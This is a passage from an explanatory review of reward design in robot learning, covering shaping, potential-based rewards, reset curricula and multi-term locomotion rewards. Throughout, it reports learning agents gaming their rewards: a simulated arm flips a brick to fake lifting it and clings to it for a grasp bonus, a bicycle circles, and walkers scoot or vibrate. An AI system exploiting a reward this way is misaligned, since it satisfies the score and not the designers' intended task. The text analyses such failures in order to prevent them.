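*The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (Hamann and Divband Soorati, 2015) later compared four of the seven classes directly. Hamann and Divband Soorati evolved simulated robots under each class, on tasks that included obstacle avoidance and repeated trips to a goal. They used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple neural networks and lets them grow. They compared the best controllers across the classes, and examined how fast evolution converged and how well those controllers could adapt. More prior knowledge made a task easier in some cases. They also caution against comparing two experiments without checking which class of score each used, since an impressive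 result may be due largely to a helpful formula.

This supports the practical case for specifying more detail, at least in simulation. But the tests concern how readily good controllers evolve, and a score that speeds up evolution could still have a loophole.

Nelson and colleagues suggest using both types in turn. The robots would first train on a tailored score until they can occasionally complete the task. They would then switch to a results-only score and compete against one another, so that the task keeps getting harder. The designer's assumptions would shape the early search but not determine the final ranking.

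### Changing the goal or helping the search

The staged approach depends on distinguishing two reasons for adding a term. In *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection methods in evolutionary robotics, Doncieux and Mouret (2014) call an addition a goal refiner if it changes what counts as a good solution, and a process helper if it only makes a good solution easier to find. In slides on the same work, Doncieux (2014) defines a goal refiner as an addition that changes the optimum, the behaviour with the highest possible score, and a process helper as one that does not.

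The Khepera's straightness factor is a goal refiner, because it lowers the score for spinning at full speed in open space from the highest possible to zero. The shaping formula of Ng and colleagues is a process helper, since they proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The bicycle's designers also intended its reward as a process helper, but it changed which policy was best, and they found this out only when they saw the bicycle riding in circles.

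Designers can rarely check this directly, because they would need to know the optimum, which is what the search is meant to find. A proof like Ng's settles the question for one family of terms. As another safeguard, designers can remove the extra term before training ends, although by then the population may have settled on a strategy that the term encouraged. Doncieux and Mouret also distinguish additions that require knowing how to solve the task from those that do not, such as novelty search, which favours behaviour unlike anything tried before.

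Some additions that look purely technical also refine the goal. One remedy for simulator exploits like those of Sims's twitching swimmers is to add random noise to the parts of the simulation that are hard to model. *Evolutionary robotics*, a review of the field, classes this noise as a goal refiner because it penalises any behaviour that depends on precise conditions, including some that might have performed better on the real robot.

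## A robot arm that would not stack Lego bricks

A robot arm that has never stacked two bricks can't learn from a reward given only for stacking them, which is another form of the bootstrap problem. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind tried to get around this by also rewarding partial progress, but the arm learned to collect the extra rewards without stacking anything. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as robotics. It is still useful for considering how detailed a reward should be, because the team tried four rewards on the same task, from very general to fairly detailed.

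The arm was a simulated Jaco, a real robot arm with six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. It had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick from a table and stack it on another. At each step a neural network received the joint angles and speeds and the positions of both bricks, and set the speed of all nine joints. Each attempt, called an episode, lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

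### Four rewards for one task

The team divided the task into reaching, grasping and stacking. At each step, the arm received a reward of 0.125 if its fingertips were close to the first brick, 0.25 if that brick was at least three centimetres above the table, and 1.0 if the bricks were stacked. The rewards continued for as long as the condition held, so a stack completed at step 50 earned about 100 by the end of the episode.

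Two more components rose smoothly, one from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and the other from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm brought the held brick closer to its place on top of the second brick.

| Reward design | What it rewarded | What the arm learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | Stacked bricks | Nothing useful |
| Grasp shaping | Stacked bricks and a lifted brick | To grasp, very slowly |
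| Reach and grasp shaping | The same, plus fingers near the brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Full composite | The same, plus the two smooth components | The full task |

An all-or-nothing reward was enough when the team trained the arm on an easier task, either lifting a brick or stacking one that was already in its gripper. Random movements occasionally achieved one of these, but hardly ever lifted a brick and then stacked it.

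With the full composite reward, the arm learned the whole task in fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than ten hours on 16 robots running in parallel. This was the most detailed reward and the only one that worked, at least when every episode began with both bricks on the table. Its levels also made success easy to recognise, because an arm that never stacked could receive at most 0.5 a step, or 75 an episode. The team found that networks averaging more than 100 an episode stacked reliably.

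### Failures on the way to a working reward

Popov and colleagues warn that small mistakes in such a reward can make learning fail completely. They describe three failures from the design stage but do not say how often each occurred.

In one case, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The final version of the grasping reward depended only on the brick's height, so an arm that held the brick at an awkward angle earned the same 0.25 as one that held it ready to stack. The quality of the grip mattered only later, when the arm tried to fit the bricks together.

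The brick-flipping arm comes from the same experiment. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning a two-centimetre-tall brick upside down moves that face from the table to the top, so the measured height rises by two centimetres even though the arm has not lifted the brick. Krcah's jumping score had the same flaw, since it tracked one block of a creature that could turn over. Measuring the brick's lowest point at every instant would have given a flipped brick a height of zero.

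Krakovna and colleagues use the case to show that even a final outcome is hard to specify. They say a fuller description would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. But Popov and colleagues describe the faulty term as a grasping reward, so it rewarded a subgoal. Their account is first-hand, so it is probably the better guide to the term's purpose. If so, the flipped brick is evidence more about the risks of specific criteria than about those of general ones.

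In the third case, the arm held on to the brick and did not stack it. Letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

### Why holding on paid

The following example uses the published reward levels, but the timings are invented for illustration. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 60 steps left. If it simply holds on, it earns

0.25 × 60 = 15

If the arm tries to stack the brick, it earns nothing for 10 steps while it releases the brick and the stack settles. It then earns 1.0 on each of the remaining 50 steps if the attempt succeeds, and nothing if it fails. With a success probability of p, the expected reward is 50p. Holding on to the brick is better whenever p is below 0.3, and an arm that has barely begun to practise stacking will succeed much less often than that.

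The problem gets worse as time runs out. With 20 steps left, holding earns 5 and stacking earns 10p, so the arm must succeed half the time to match holding. With 13 steps left, holding earns 3.25 and even a perfect attempt at stacking earns 3. An arm that is still learning and takes a long time to grasp the brick therefore has the least to gain from letting go of it.

If a skilled arm has p = 0.95 and 60 steps left, stacking earns 47.5 and holding earns 15, so the highest-scoring policy in this example is to stack the bricks, as the designers wanted. But an arm that never lets go gets none of the practice that would raise p, so more training may not help.

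By the same arithmetic, the full composite reward should have discouraged stacking even more. An arm that held the brick at its destination could earn up to 0.5 per step, which raises the threshold for p from 0.3 to 0.6. The reward worked anyway, probably because an arm holding the brick there has only a small movement left to make, so an attempt is much more likely to succeed.

It also helped that the arm kept receiving the stacking reward after the stack was complete. If the episode had instead ended with a single reward of 1.0, the arm could have earned more by holding the brick for five steps (1.25) than by stacking it, even if stacking were certain to succeed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this danger in a model with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state that earns nothing, and each attempt to leave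 succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent enters a subgoal state with a true reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which earns M and leads back to the waiting state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on gets an average reward of about 0.19 a step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the subgoal a reward of +1, a twentieth of the goal's. Always moving on now averages about 0.21, but staying at the subgoal gives 1 on every step. The agent therefore stays, and its average true reward falls to −1, the worst possible result.

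Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a small reward for a subgoal this harmful. The agent can reach the real goal only rarely, and it can stay at the subgoal, or return to it often, while achieving little of value. The Lego arm could hold its brick indefinitely, but it could also keep earning reward from a finished stack, so stacking could still earn more than holding the brick.

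A designer can discourage a robot from holding on to an object by giving more weight to letting go. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) gives grasping an object's handle a weight of 10 and releasing the object at the goal a weight of 100. Another term, also with a weight of 100, rewards the robot for opening its gripper once it reaches the right stage. This approach deals with the problem by making the reward more detailed, so the designer has to set more weights.

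### Rewarding changes instead of situations

A more general remedy is to reward the robot for getting closer to its goal and subtract the same amount when it moves back. The reward for the circling bicycle did not include this penalty. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had asked their learning algorithm to learn to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time.

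Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the fault to a bicycle moving along four positions in a row, with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right between positions. A move to the right now gives 2 and a move to the left still gives −1, so moving one step right and one step back gives a net reward of 1. With no time limit and no discounting, the bicycle can collect more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

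Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known bugs of this type to shaping rewards that were not based on a potential, the function Φ in their safe form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a run of T steps, starting at s₀ and ending at s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + ... + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

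This is a telescoping sum. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whichever policy the robot follows. If γ is below 1 and the run continues indefinitely, the end term shrinks to zero. If episodes end, the designer can make the end term zero by setting Φ to zero at every ending. Shaping then changes every policy's total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so a policy that was 7 points better than another stays 7 points better. Klassen notes that a nearly optimal policy therefore also stays nearly optimal.

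For the bicycle, let the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let γ be 1. A move to the right earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move to the left earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added shaping.

The same form removes the reason for holding the brick in the earlier example. Each step with stacked bricks still earns 1.0, but a potential of 0.25 for a held brick replaces the grasping reward, and this potential is set to zero when the episode ends. With γ = 1, once the arm is holding the brick, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −0.25 whatever it does. Holding on therefore totals −0.25, and trying to stack totals 50p − 0.25. Trying to stack is now better for any p above zero, whereas before p had to be above 0.3.

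Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping produces the same updates as leaving the reward unchanged and using Φ to set the initial estimates. This gives another way to understand the result, because Φ acts as a first guess that experience can correct. A bonus for every step spent holding a brick is part of what the algorithm maximises, so experience will not correct it.

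Designers still use this idea when a per-step reward goes wrong. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a paper on robots that transport objects and people, a reward for accurate placement at every time step led the robot to rush to the goal at the expense of accuracy, because arriving early gave it more steps on which to earn reward. The researchers instead rewarded the change in the placement signal since the previous step, so the total depended on net improvement. They also gave a separate reward for returning to a rest posture only when the object was at the goal. Otherwise the robot could push the object aside as it withdrew and still collect that reward.

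### What the guarantee leaves open

Potential-based shaping cannot repair a wrong task reward. If a designer used the height of the brick's bottom face as the task reward, flipping the brick would remain just as good a strategy no matter how much potential-based shaping was added.

The designer also has to choose Φ. In theory, the ideal choice is the optimal value function, which gives the total future reward that the best policy would obtain from each situation. A robot with that potential would need to look only one step ahead. But a designer who could write down that function would already have largely solved the task, so in practice Φ has to be an estimate.

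Ng and colleagues tried such estimates on a grid where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Every step cost 1, and their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. On another grid, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before it reached the goal. There they used

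Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals already achieved and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, collecting a flag raises the potential by 8. A designer could treat reaching, grasping and stacking in the same way, and take the credit back when the arm drops the brick.

A poor estimate does not change which policy is best, but it can still misdirect the search for it. If Φ is closeness to a lamp, a light-seeking robot would still be rewarded early on for entering dead ends, and an algorithm that explores too little may never learn that those rewards were misleading.

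The proof also concerns the best policy, which real training may not reach. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed. They added rewards for an upright torso, a chosen body height and well-aligned legs, either as ordinary bonuses or as changes in potential. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but it was much less sensitive to badly chosen weights. When the researchers varied the weights on these rewards from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, heavily weighted ordinary bonuses made the robot satisfy them at the expense of its running.

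Even at the tuned weights, the ordinary bonuses visibly affected posture. With a target height of 0.60 metres, the robot trained on them ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, while the one trained on potentials ran at 0.639. Without any shaping, the robot ran with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. Potentials don't change which policy is best, but they could still have corrected the legs if training without shaping had stopped short of the best policy.

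Another possible explanation is that Jeon and colleagues did not use the exact formula. The learning algorithm had a discount factor of 0.99, but they set γ to 1 in the shaping reward to make training more stable. Under the exact formula, a robot that stays in a good position with potential Φ loses 0.01Φ at every step. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that removing this small penalty technically gives up the guarantee.

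### Starting partway through the task

Popov and colleagues also tried another remedy, which was to change where the episodes began and leave the reward as it was. An arm that starts with the brick just above its destination may complete the stack by accident, and so receive the reward for the task itself. Once it can finish from there, it can learn to finish from a slightly earlier start.

This has an advantage over ordinary shaping because it does not change the best action in a given situation, which depends on the rewards still to come and not on where the episode started. An arm trained this way with a reward only for stacking earns nothing for holding a brick, so it gives up no reward by trying to stack it.

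The team first mixed ordinary starts with ones where the brick was already in the gripper. All three shaped rewards worked better, and some networks trained with grasp shaping now solved the full task. The stacking-only reward still failed, probably because the gap between the two starting points was too wide. An arm that could stack a brick already in its gripper still got no reward for picking one up from the table.

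The team then started episodes from points throughout the task. A previously trained controller performed the task for a random number of steps, and the learning arm took over from wherever the controller had stopped. With these starts, the stacking-only reward was enough. Every network learned a robust policy within 1 million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. Training episodes lasted only 50 steps, but the tests used the full 150.

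The method still relied on the designers' knowledge, but through the starting points instead of the reward. Those starting points came from a controller that could already do the task, and training from ordinary starting positions had produced such a controller only with the full composite reward. Popov and colleagues note that a human demonstrator could supply the starting points instead, which would avoid the need for a shaped reward.

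To test robustness, the team ran learned policies from 1,000 random starts on each task. The policies succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time at grasping, 98.2 per cent at stacking a brick already in the gripper, and 95.5 per cent at the full task. The paper does not link these figures to a particular reward design, so they cannot show whether shaping or better starting points produced the more reliable arm. All the tests were run in simulation, where the program had the exact positions of both bricks.

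*Gen2Dex* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of starting points more cleanly, because the reward stayed the same throughout. The researchers trained simulated robot hands to reproduce ten tasks from generated videos of human hands. When every episode began at the start of the task, the hands learned two of the ten. Starting at random points along the video raised this to five. Starting near the end and moving the start back as the hands improved raised it to nine. But the starting positions had to be physically possible. When the researchers took them directly from the videos, in which hands often overlapped with objects, the hands learned none of the tasks.

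One of Qiu and colleagues' tasks was passing a drill from one hand to the other. Three rival methods all ended with both hands still holding it, much like the arm that kept its brick. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the new grasp and the release being hard to discover together, and their own method avoided the problem by starting some episodes after the handover. A robot can therefore fail to let go because it hasn't explored enough, even without a bonus for holding on.

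Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need for a demonstrator. Their program generates starting positions automatically, with the gripper away from the object, close to it, holding it in the air, or handling it near the goal. The designer supplies the object, the goal positions and the robot's working area. They used the same reward for all the tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and screwing a leg into a table. The reward gave success a weight of 1.0 and also had terms for reaching the object and bringing it closer to the goal, each with a weight of 0.1, so it was not purely sparse.

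In simulation, the trained policies succeeded 95 per cent of the time with the peg, 94 per cent with the table leg and 90 per cent at inserting a drawer into a cabinet. The drawer policy flipped the drawer repeatedly and then pushed it in, rather than picking it up in a stable grasp. This was a legitimate solution because the drawer ended up where the designers wanted it. On a real robot, camera-based versions of the policies succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the peg and 56 per cent with the leg, but only 15 per cent with the drawer. Yin and colleagues found that flipping the drawer was especially sensitive to small differences between the simulated arm's movements and the real one's.

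## Walking robots: twenty reward terms, a handful, or energy alone

Rewards for legged robots are usually much longer than the one used to train DeepMind's arm to stack bricks. One or two terms can specify where a robot should go and how fast, but many gaits that satisfy those terms would damage a real robot or make it fall. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) uses 23 terms to train simulated robots with two, four or six legs. The paper is about improving robot bodies and takes its walking task from earlier work, so its reward is a fair sample of current practice.

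### Twenty-three terms

The main term compares the robot's horizontal velocity v with the commanded velocity v*:

2.0 × exp(−|v − v*|²/0.25)

A perfect match earns 2.0, and an error of half a metre per second earns 0.74. A similar term with a weight of 1.0 rewards turning at the commanded rate. Two bonuses of 0.05 reward the robot for not having fallen. The other 19 terms are penalties.

| Penalties on | What costs reward (weight) |
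|---|---|
| The trunk | Bouncing up and down (2.0), jolting (0.0001), rocking (0.05), tilting (10), being too high or too low (30) |
| The joints | Straying from a default pose (20), exceeding position limits (40), nearing speed limits (5), moving fast (0.0004), accelerating (0.000005) |
| Effort | Torque (0.0004), power delivered by the motors (0.0004) |
| Motor commands | Changing abruptly (3.0), changing unevenly (0.1) |
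| Collisions | Each contact between the robot's own parts (2.0) |
| The feet | Landing too soon after lift-off (3.0), lifting both feet of a pair at once (1.0), slipping (0.1), moving down fast (0.2) |

The weights multiply quantities in different units, so their sizes are not directly comparable. A trunk tilted by 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, reduces the reward by 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. A trunk ten centimetres too low reduces it by 30 × 0.1² = 0.3, and joints that are all 0.2 radians from the default pose reduce it by 20 × 0.2² = 0.8. A robot with all three faults loses 2.0 of the 3.0 it can get for moving exactly as commanded.

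Bohlinger and Peters combine the terms as follows:

r = max(tracking + c × (0.05 − penalties), 0) + 0.05c

The coefficient c starts at 0 and can rise to 1 as training goes well, so the robot learns to move before it has to move neatly. The max function replaces a negative total with zero. Without it, a clumsy robot could get negative reward at every step, and its best strategy would be to fall over and end the episode. But once the penalties outweigh the tracking reward, a worse gait doesn't reduce the reward any further.

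### What the penalties are there to stop

Engineers often add a penalty after watching a robot do something they didn't want. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots, earlier versions scraped their calves along the ground when walking backwards, so the researchers penalised thigh and calf contact. Other versions drove joints to their limits for a single time step, so the researchers added a large penalty for that. They also put large weights on foot clearance and time in the air so that the robot would lift its feet.

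Without such terms, a robot can follow a velocity command by shuffling. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) rewards air time in humanoids for this reason, and also penalises sliding the feet and standing with them too far apart. Terms for the trunk have a similar purpose. For example, *FT-WBC* (2026) penalises roll and pitch speeds to stop the body from rocking.

Reward terms with the same name can address opposite faults. Bohlinger and Peters use an air-time term to discourage hurried steps, penalising a foot that lands after less than about 0.4 seconds in the air, adjusted for the robot's size. The air-time term in *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discourages long steps by penalising a humanoid's foot for staying up longer than 0.4 seconds.

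The best evidence that a term matters comes from removing it. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) removed either the reward for foot height or the one for not stumbling from a humanoid's training. In each case the robot stepped faster, and its feet hit the ground with force spikes that could have damaged the hardware. But when *Acrobotics* (2025) removed a penalty on changes in torque from a quadruped's reward, performance hardly changed. That penalty's weight was one millionth of the weight on the penalty for abrupt commands.

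A term that prevents one fault can also reward another. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a robot that had to step on a series of targets. It was rewarded for keeping its feet on targets it had already reached, for not slipping and for moving smoothly. The robot could earn all three rewards in full by standing still, so the researchers added a term to stop it from staying in place.

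The balance between terms can also be wrong. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a robot with flat, slab-like legs that was meant to learn to roll. It rocked in place when spinning had too much weight, and hopped like a frog when heading for the goal had too much. Changing the weights never produced proper rolling. The robot learned to roll only after the researchers locked its outer joints so that its legs formed a rimless wheel, which built part of the solution into the body.

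### The case for fewer than ten

A reward with many terms is hard to tune. Testing every combination of three values per weight would take 3⁹ = 19,683 training runs for nine terms and about 3.5 billion for twenty. So engineers instead adjust a few weights at a time by trial and error, and some now use language models to write the terms.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, argue that rewards with more than 20 terms are difficult to tune and often make training brittle. They add a term only if the robot needs it, and they count fewer than ten:

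- rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate
- a reward for lifting the swinging foot to a set height
- a penalty for straying from a default pose
- penalties that keep the feet parallel and stop them from crossing
- a bonus for every step without a fall
- penalties that keep the torso upright
- a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands.

Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, and for three learning algorithms. With the two faster algorithms, training took 15 minutes on one graphics card. A designer can therefore test several changes an hour, without working out how each one interacts with a dozen other terms. They also wanted to leave the robot free to find its own style of walking.

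The walking policies transferred to both real robots. In separate experiments that rewarded copying human movements, a real G1 danced for more than two minutes and lifted a box. These demonstrations show that a short reward can produce a working humanoid, but without success rates they don't show how reliable it is. The training curves compare learning algorithms under the same short reward, so they don't show what a longer one would have added. The reward alone doesn't explain the fast training, since PPO, a standard algorithm, took much longer with the same terms.

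### The case for detail

Yu and colleagues use 20 reward terms for ordinary locomotion and add two more, one for safe footholds and one for human-like style. Their humanoid has to climb stairs and cross gaps, where a good average speed isn't enough. If a flat foot overhangs an edge, it has less support and the robot may slip. A penalty when the foot lands comes too late to help much in correcting the swing that put it there.

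They therefore trained a separate model to predict where a swinging foot would land. The foothold reward is

exp(−(ρ₁ + ρ₂)²/0.0625)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the fractions of each sole without support. For a foot in the air, the program uses the fraction expected at the predicted landing place. With one foot fully supported and a tenth of the other overhanging, the reward is 0.85. With a quarter overhanging, it drops to 0.37. The robot thus gets feedback throughout the swing.

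In simulation, removing this reward, or only its predictive part, reduced success more than any other change tested. Without the style reward, the robot still climbed stairs but used 18 per cent more power. In hardware tests, the robot went up stairs, went down stairs and climbed a 40-centimetre platform in all 20 trials of each, and crossed an 80-centimetre gap in 19 of 20. It also walked 1.3 kilometres outdoors in 40 minutes without a reset.

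This is stronger hardware evidence than Seo and colleagues provide, and it comes from harder terrain. But Yu and colleagues removed only the foothold and style rewards and kept the 20 ordinary terms. Their results support adding detail to the reward where a task has a specific danger, but do not show how many of the other terms the robot needed.

### A direct comparison

Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, come closest to testing short and long rewards on the same robot. They started with a simulated two-legged walker and a reward based only on its speed:

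r = (5 × clip(v/v*, 0, 1) + 1)/6

The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. Standing still earns one sixth, and moving forward at or above the commanded speed earns 1, whatever the posture. The walker learned to scoot with the top of its torso dragging on the ground.

In simulation, a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot, was trained with a reward that had only two terms, one for matching the commanded speed and one for moving forward. It moved by vibrating its legs, with irregular footsteps, and scored about as well as a version that trotted. With 21 tuned terms, the same type of robot learned a gait that was stable on real hardware, although its feet struck the ground rather hard.

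The 21-term reward clearly beat the two-term reward alone, but Xing and colleagues also produced a good gait without changing the two-term reward. They recorded a simulated Go2 trotting under a conventional controller, which plans each movement using its own cost function, and mixed the recordings into the learning algorithm's training data. When the recordings made up a quarter of the data, the robot learned to trot in all five training runs. At a commanded 0.5 metres per second, its typical speed error in simulation was 0.067 metres per second, compared with 0.091 for the 21-term reward. When they replaced the trotting data with bounding data, the robot learned to bound.

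The reward scored trotting and vibrating about equally, so the recordings determined which one the robot learned. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the specification into the controller's design rather than removing it. They also expect the recordings to have less influence in longer training, because the robot's own experience will increasingly resemble them. Their comparison omits a reward of intermediate length, like that of Seo and colleagues.

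### Where the specification goes

Seo and colleagues' reward also depends on choices outside the formula. An episode ends if any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground, so the robot gains nothing by scooting. The humanoid that pushed itself along on its hips did so only after researchers had removed a termination rule. Seo and colleagues also train on a mixture of flat and rough ground, push the robot at intervals, and randomly vary its mass, ground friction and motor delay. They add mirrored copies of the robot's experience to encourage a symmetrical gait.

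Even the formula is not a general criterion, because its terms for foot height, default pose and parallel feet prescribe how to walk. It has fewer of these specific terms than usual, and the training conditions specify more of the behavior.

That move can still be worthwhile. A real robot will meet rough ground and pushes, and training with them leaves it free to find any gait that copes, whereas a target foot height rules out some of those gaits in advance. Mirrored data and termination rules are closer to the penalties they replace, because the designer still has to decide which movements are unacceptable.

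How detailed the reward must be also depends on the robot's body. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) describes the default rewards in Isaac Lab, a widely used simulation package. The Go2 gets little more than velocity tracking and a weak reward for air time. Boston Dynamics' Spot, a larger quadruped, gets extra terms for diagonal footfalls, foot height, slipping and body angle. Humanoids get terms that hold their hips, arms and torso near a default position, and a large penalty for falling.

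Some engineers replace penalties with constraints. A penalty lets the robot trade a fault for something else, so it may accept slipping feet if that makes it fast enough. A constraint sets a limit:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J is the total reward of a policy π, C is the amount of some fault, such as slipping, and d is the largest amount the designer will accept. The policy must keep C within d, even if exceeding it would make the robot faster.

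*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) gives an example with two rewards, one for moving faster than one metre per second and one for using little torque. On their own, they produced a gait with three faults, including slipping feet and a body that touched the ground. To fix the gait with penalties, the engineer had to raise the weight on body contact and adjust the weight on slipping both up and down. Adding three constraints, one at a time, fixed all three faults and produced a trot. The constraints made tuning easier, but the engineer still had to notice each fault and set a limit for it.

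### Energy as the second term

Energy offers a way to discourage many faults with one quantity. Vibrating legs, slipping feet and needless joint movements all tend to waste it. The usual form is

r = r_task + λ·r_energy

where r_energy is minus the energy used and λ sets its price. A robot that has to find its own power would feel the cost directly, but a robot in ordinary training pays only what the designer charges.

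The right weight on energy depends on how much reward the robot gets for standing still. Suppose the task reward is exp(−(v − v*)²/0.25), as in the 23-term reward but with a weight of 1, and the energy penalty counts only the energy that walking uses beyond standing. At a commanded speed v* of 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still gets exp(−4), or 0.02. A robot that walks at exactly the commanded speed gets 1 minus the weighted energy penalty, so walking scores higher than standing still if that penalty is below 0.98. At 0.3 metres per second, a robot that stands still gets exp(−0.36), or 0.70, so walking scores higher only if the penalty is below 0.30.

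| Commanded speed (m/s) | Reward for standing still | Walking pays if its weighted cost per second is below | The same limit per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The last column shows that slow commands are not always a problem. If a robot used the same energy per metre at every speed, walking at 0.3 metres per second would be about as worthwhile as walking at 1.0. But stepping uses some energy at a rate that does not fall as the robot slows down, so a slower robot uses more of it per metre. At 0.1 metres per second, the limit is strict even for a robot without this fixed energy use.

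Even when walking is worth the energy penalty, the energy term slightly distorts the task. If the penalty is 0.4 per metre, the robot in this example earns the highest total reward at about 0.05 metres per second below the commanded speed. At that point, the reward gained by speeding up slightly would equal the added energy penalty.

### Gaits that emerged from saving energy

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a 12-kilogram quadruped with a reward that had no terms for feet, footfall patterns or posture. Apart from penalties for drifting sideways and turning, it was

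r = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − 0.04P

The first part is a survival bonus, and P is mechanical power, the sum of torque times speed over all 12 joints. This form avoids the problem in the table. A motionless robot earns 20v* − 20v* = 0 at any commanded speed, while a robot moving at the right speed earns 20v* − 0.04P. Walking therefore earns more than standing still whenever P/v*, the energy per metre, is below 500 joules.

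The robot stayed well under this limit. In simulation it used 31 units of energy per metre at a commanded speed of 0.375 metres per second, 41 at 0.9 and 91 at 1.5. A conventional controller with a pre-programmed gait used 87 units per metre at the lowest speed, nearly three times as much. If the units are joules, the robot's cost of transport (energy divided by weight and distance) was about 0.26 at that speed.

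Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each speed, and each developed a different gait. At low speed the robot walked, moving its legs one after another. At medium speed it trotted on diagonal pairs, and at high speed it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The same gaits appeared on the real robot. Without the energy term, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors.

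Slipping, torque and abrupt commands also decreased during training, although the reward had no terms for them. This is the best evidence in this section that one general criterion can replace several specific ones. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a reward based on energy per distance. The quadrupeds used a four-beat walk at low speeds and a trot at higher ones, and the paper gives a guideline for setting the weight.

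But the gaits of Fu and colleagues depended on more than energy. They trained on gently uneven ground, and when they made it perfectly flat, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. They also ended an episode if the body dropped below 28 centimetres or tilted too far, and let the policy move each joint only within a limited range around the standing pose. These rules excluded crawling and many other odd postures, regardless of how much energy they used.

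Training one policy for all three speeds did not work at first either. The policy learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speeds, where bouncing would have used less energy. Fu and colleagues fixed this by first training the new policy to copy the three specialists. They did not change the reward, so the earlier failure probably came from the search for a policy, not from the reward.

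Energy also explains part of how people walk. Suppose a walker uses a + bv² units of energy per second at speed v. Minimising energy per second predicts that people stand still (v = 0), but minimising energy per metre, a/v + bv, predicts that they walk at v = √(a/b). Fu and colleagues cite biomechanical studies that use energy to explain human gaits and horses' changes of gait. They also cite a computer model with a point for a body and massless legs, in which minimising energy produced both walking and running. They note, however, that most biomechanical studies cover straight-line movement on flat ground, whereas everyday walking comes in short, irregular bouts. A robot that trots to save energy shows that energy is enough to produce that gait under those training conditions, but not that animals or people choose their gaits for the same reason.

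### Removing the price

The weight λ is hard to set because a good value for one task can be wrong for another. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025), Peri, Perincherry and colleagues trained a simulated dog to run with a λ of 0.1, but it crawled. The same value worked well for walking.

*Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, by Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, replaces the weighted sum with an order of priority. The method looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those with the best possible task reward. Because nobody knows the best reward in advance, the program trains a second policy on the task alone and uses its score as the standard. If the main policy scores lower, the program gives the task more weight.

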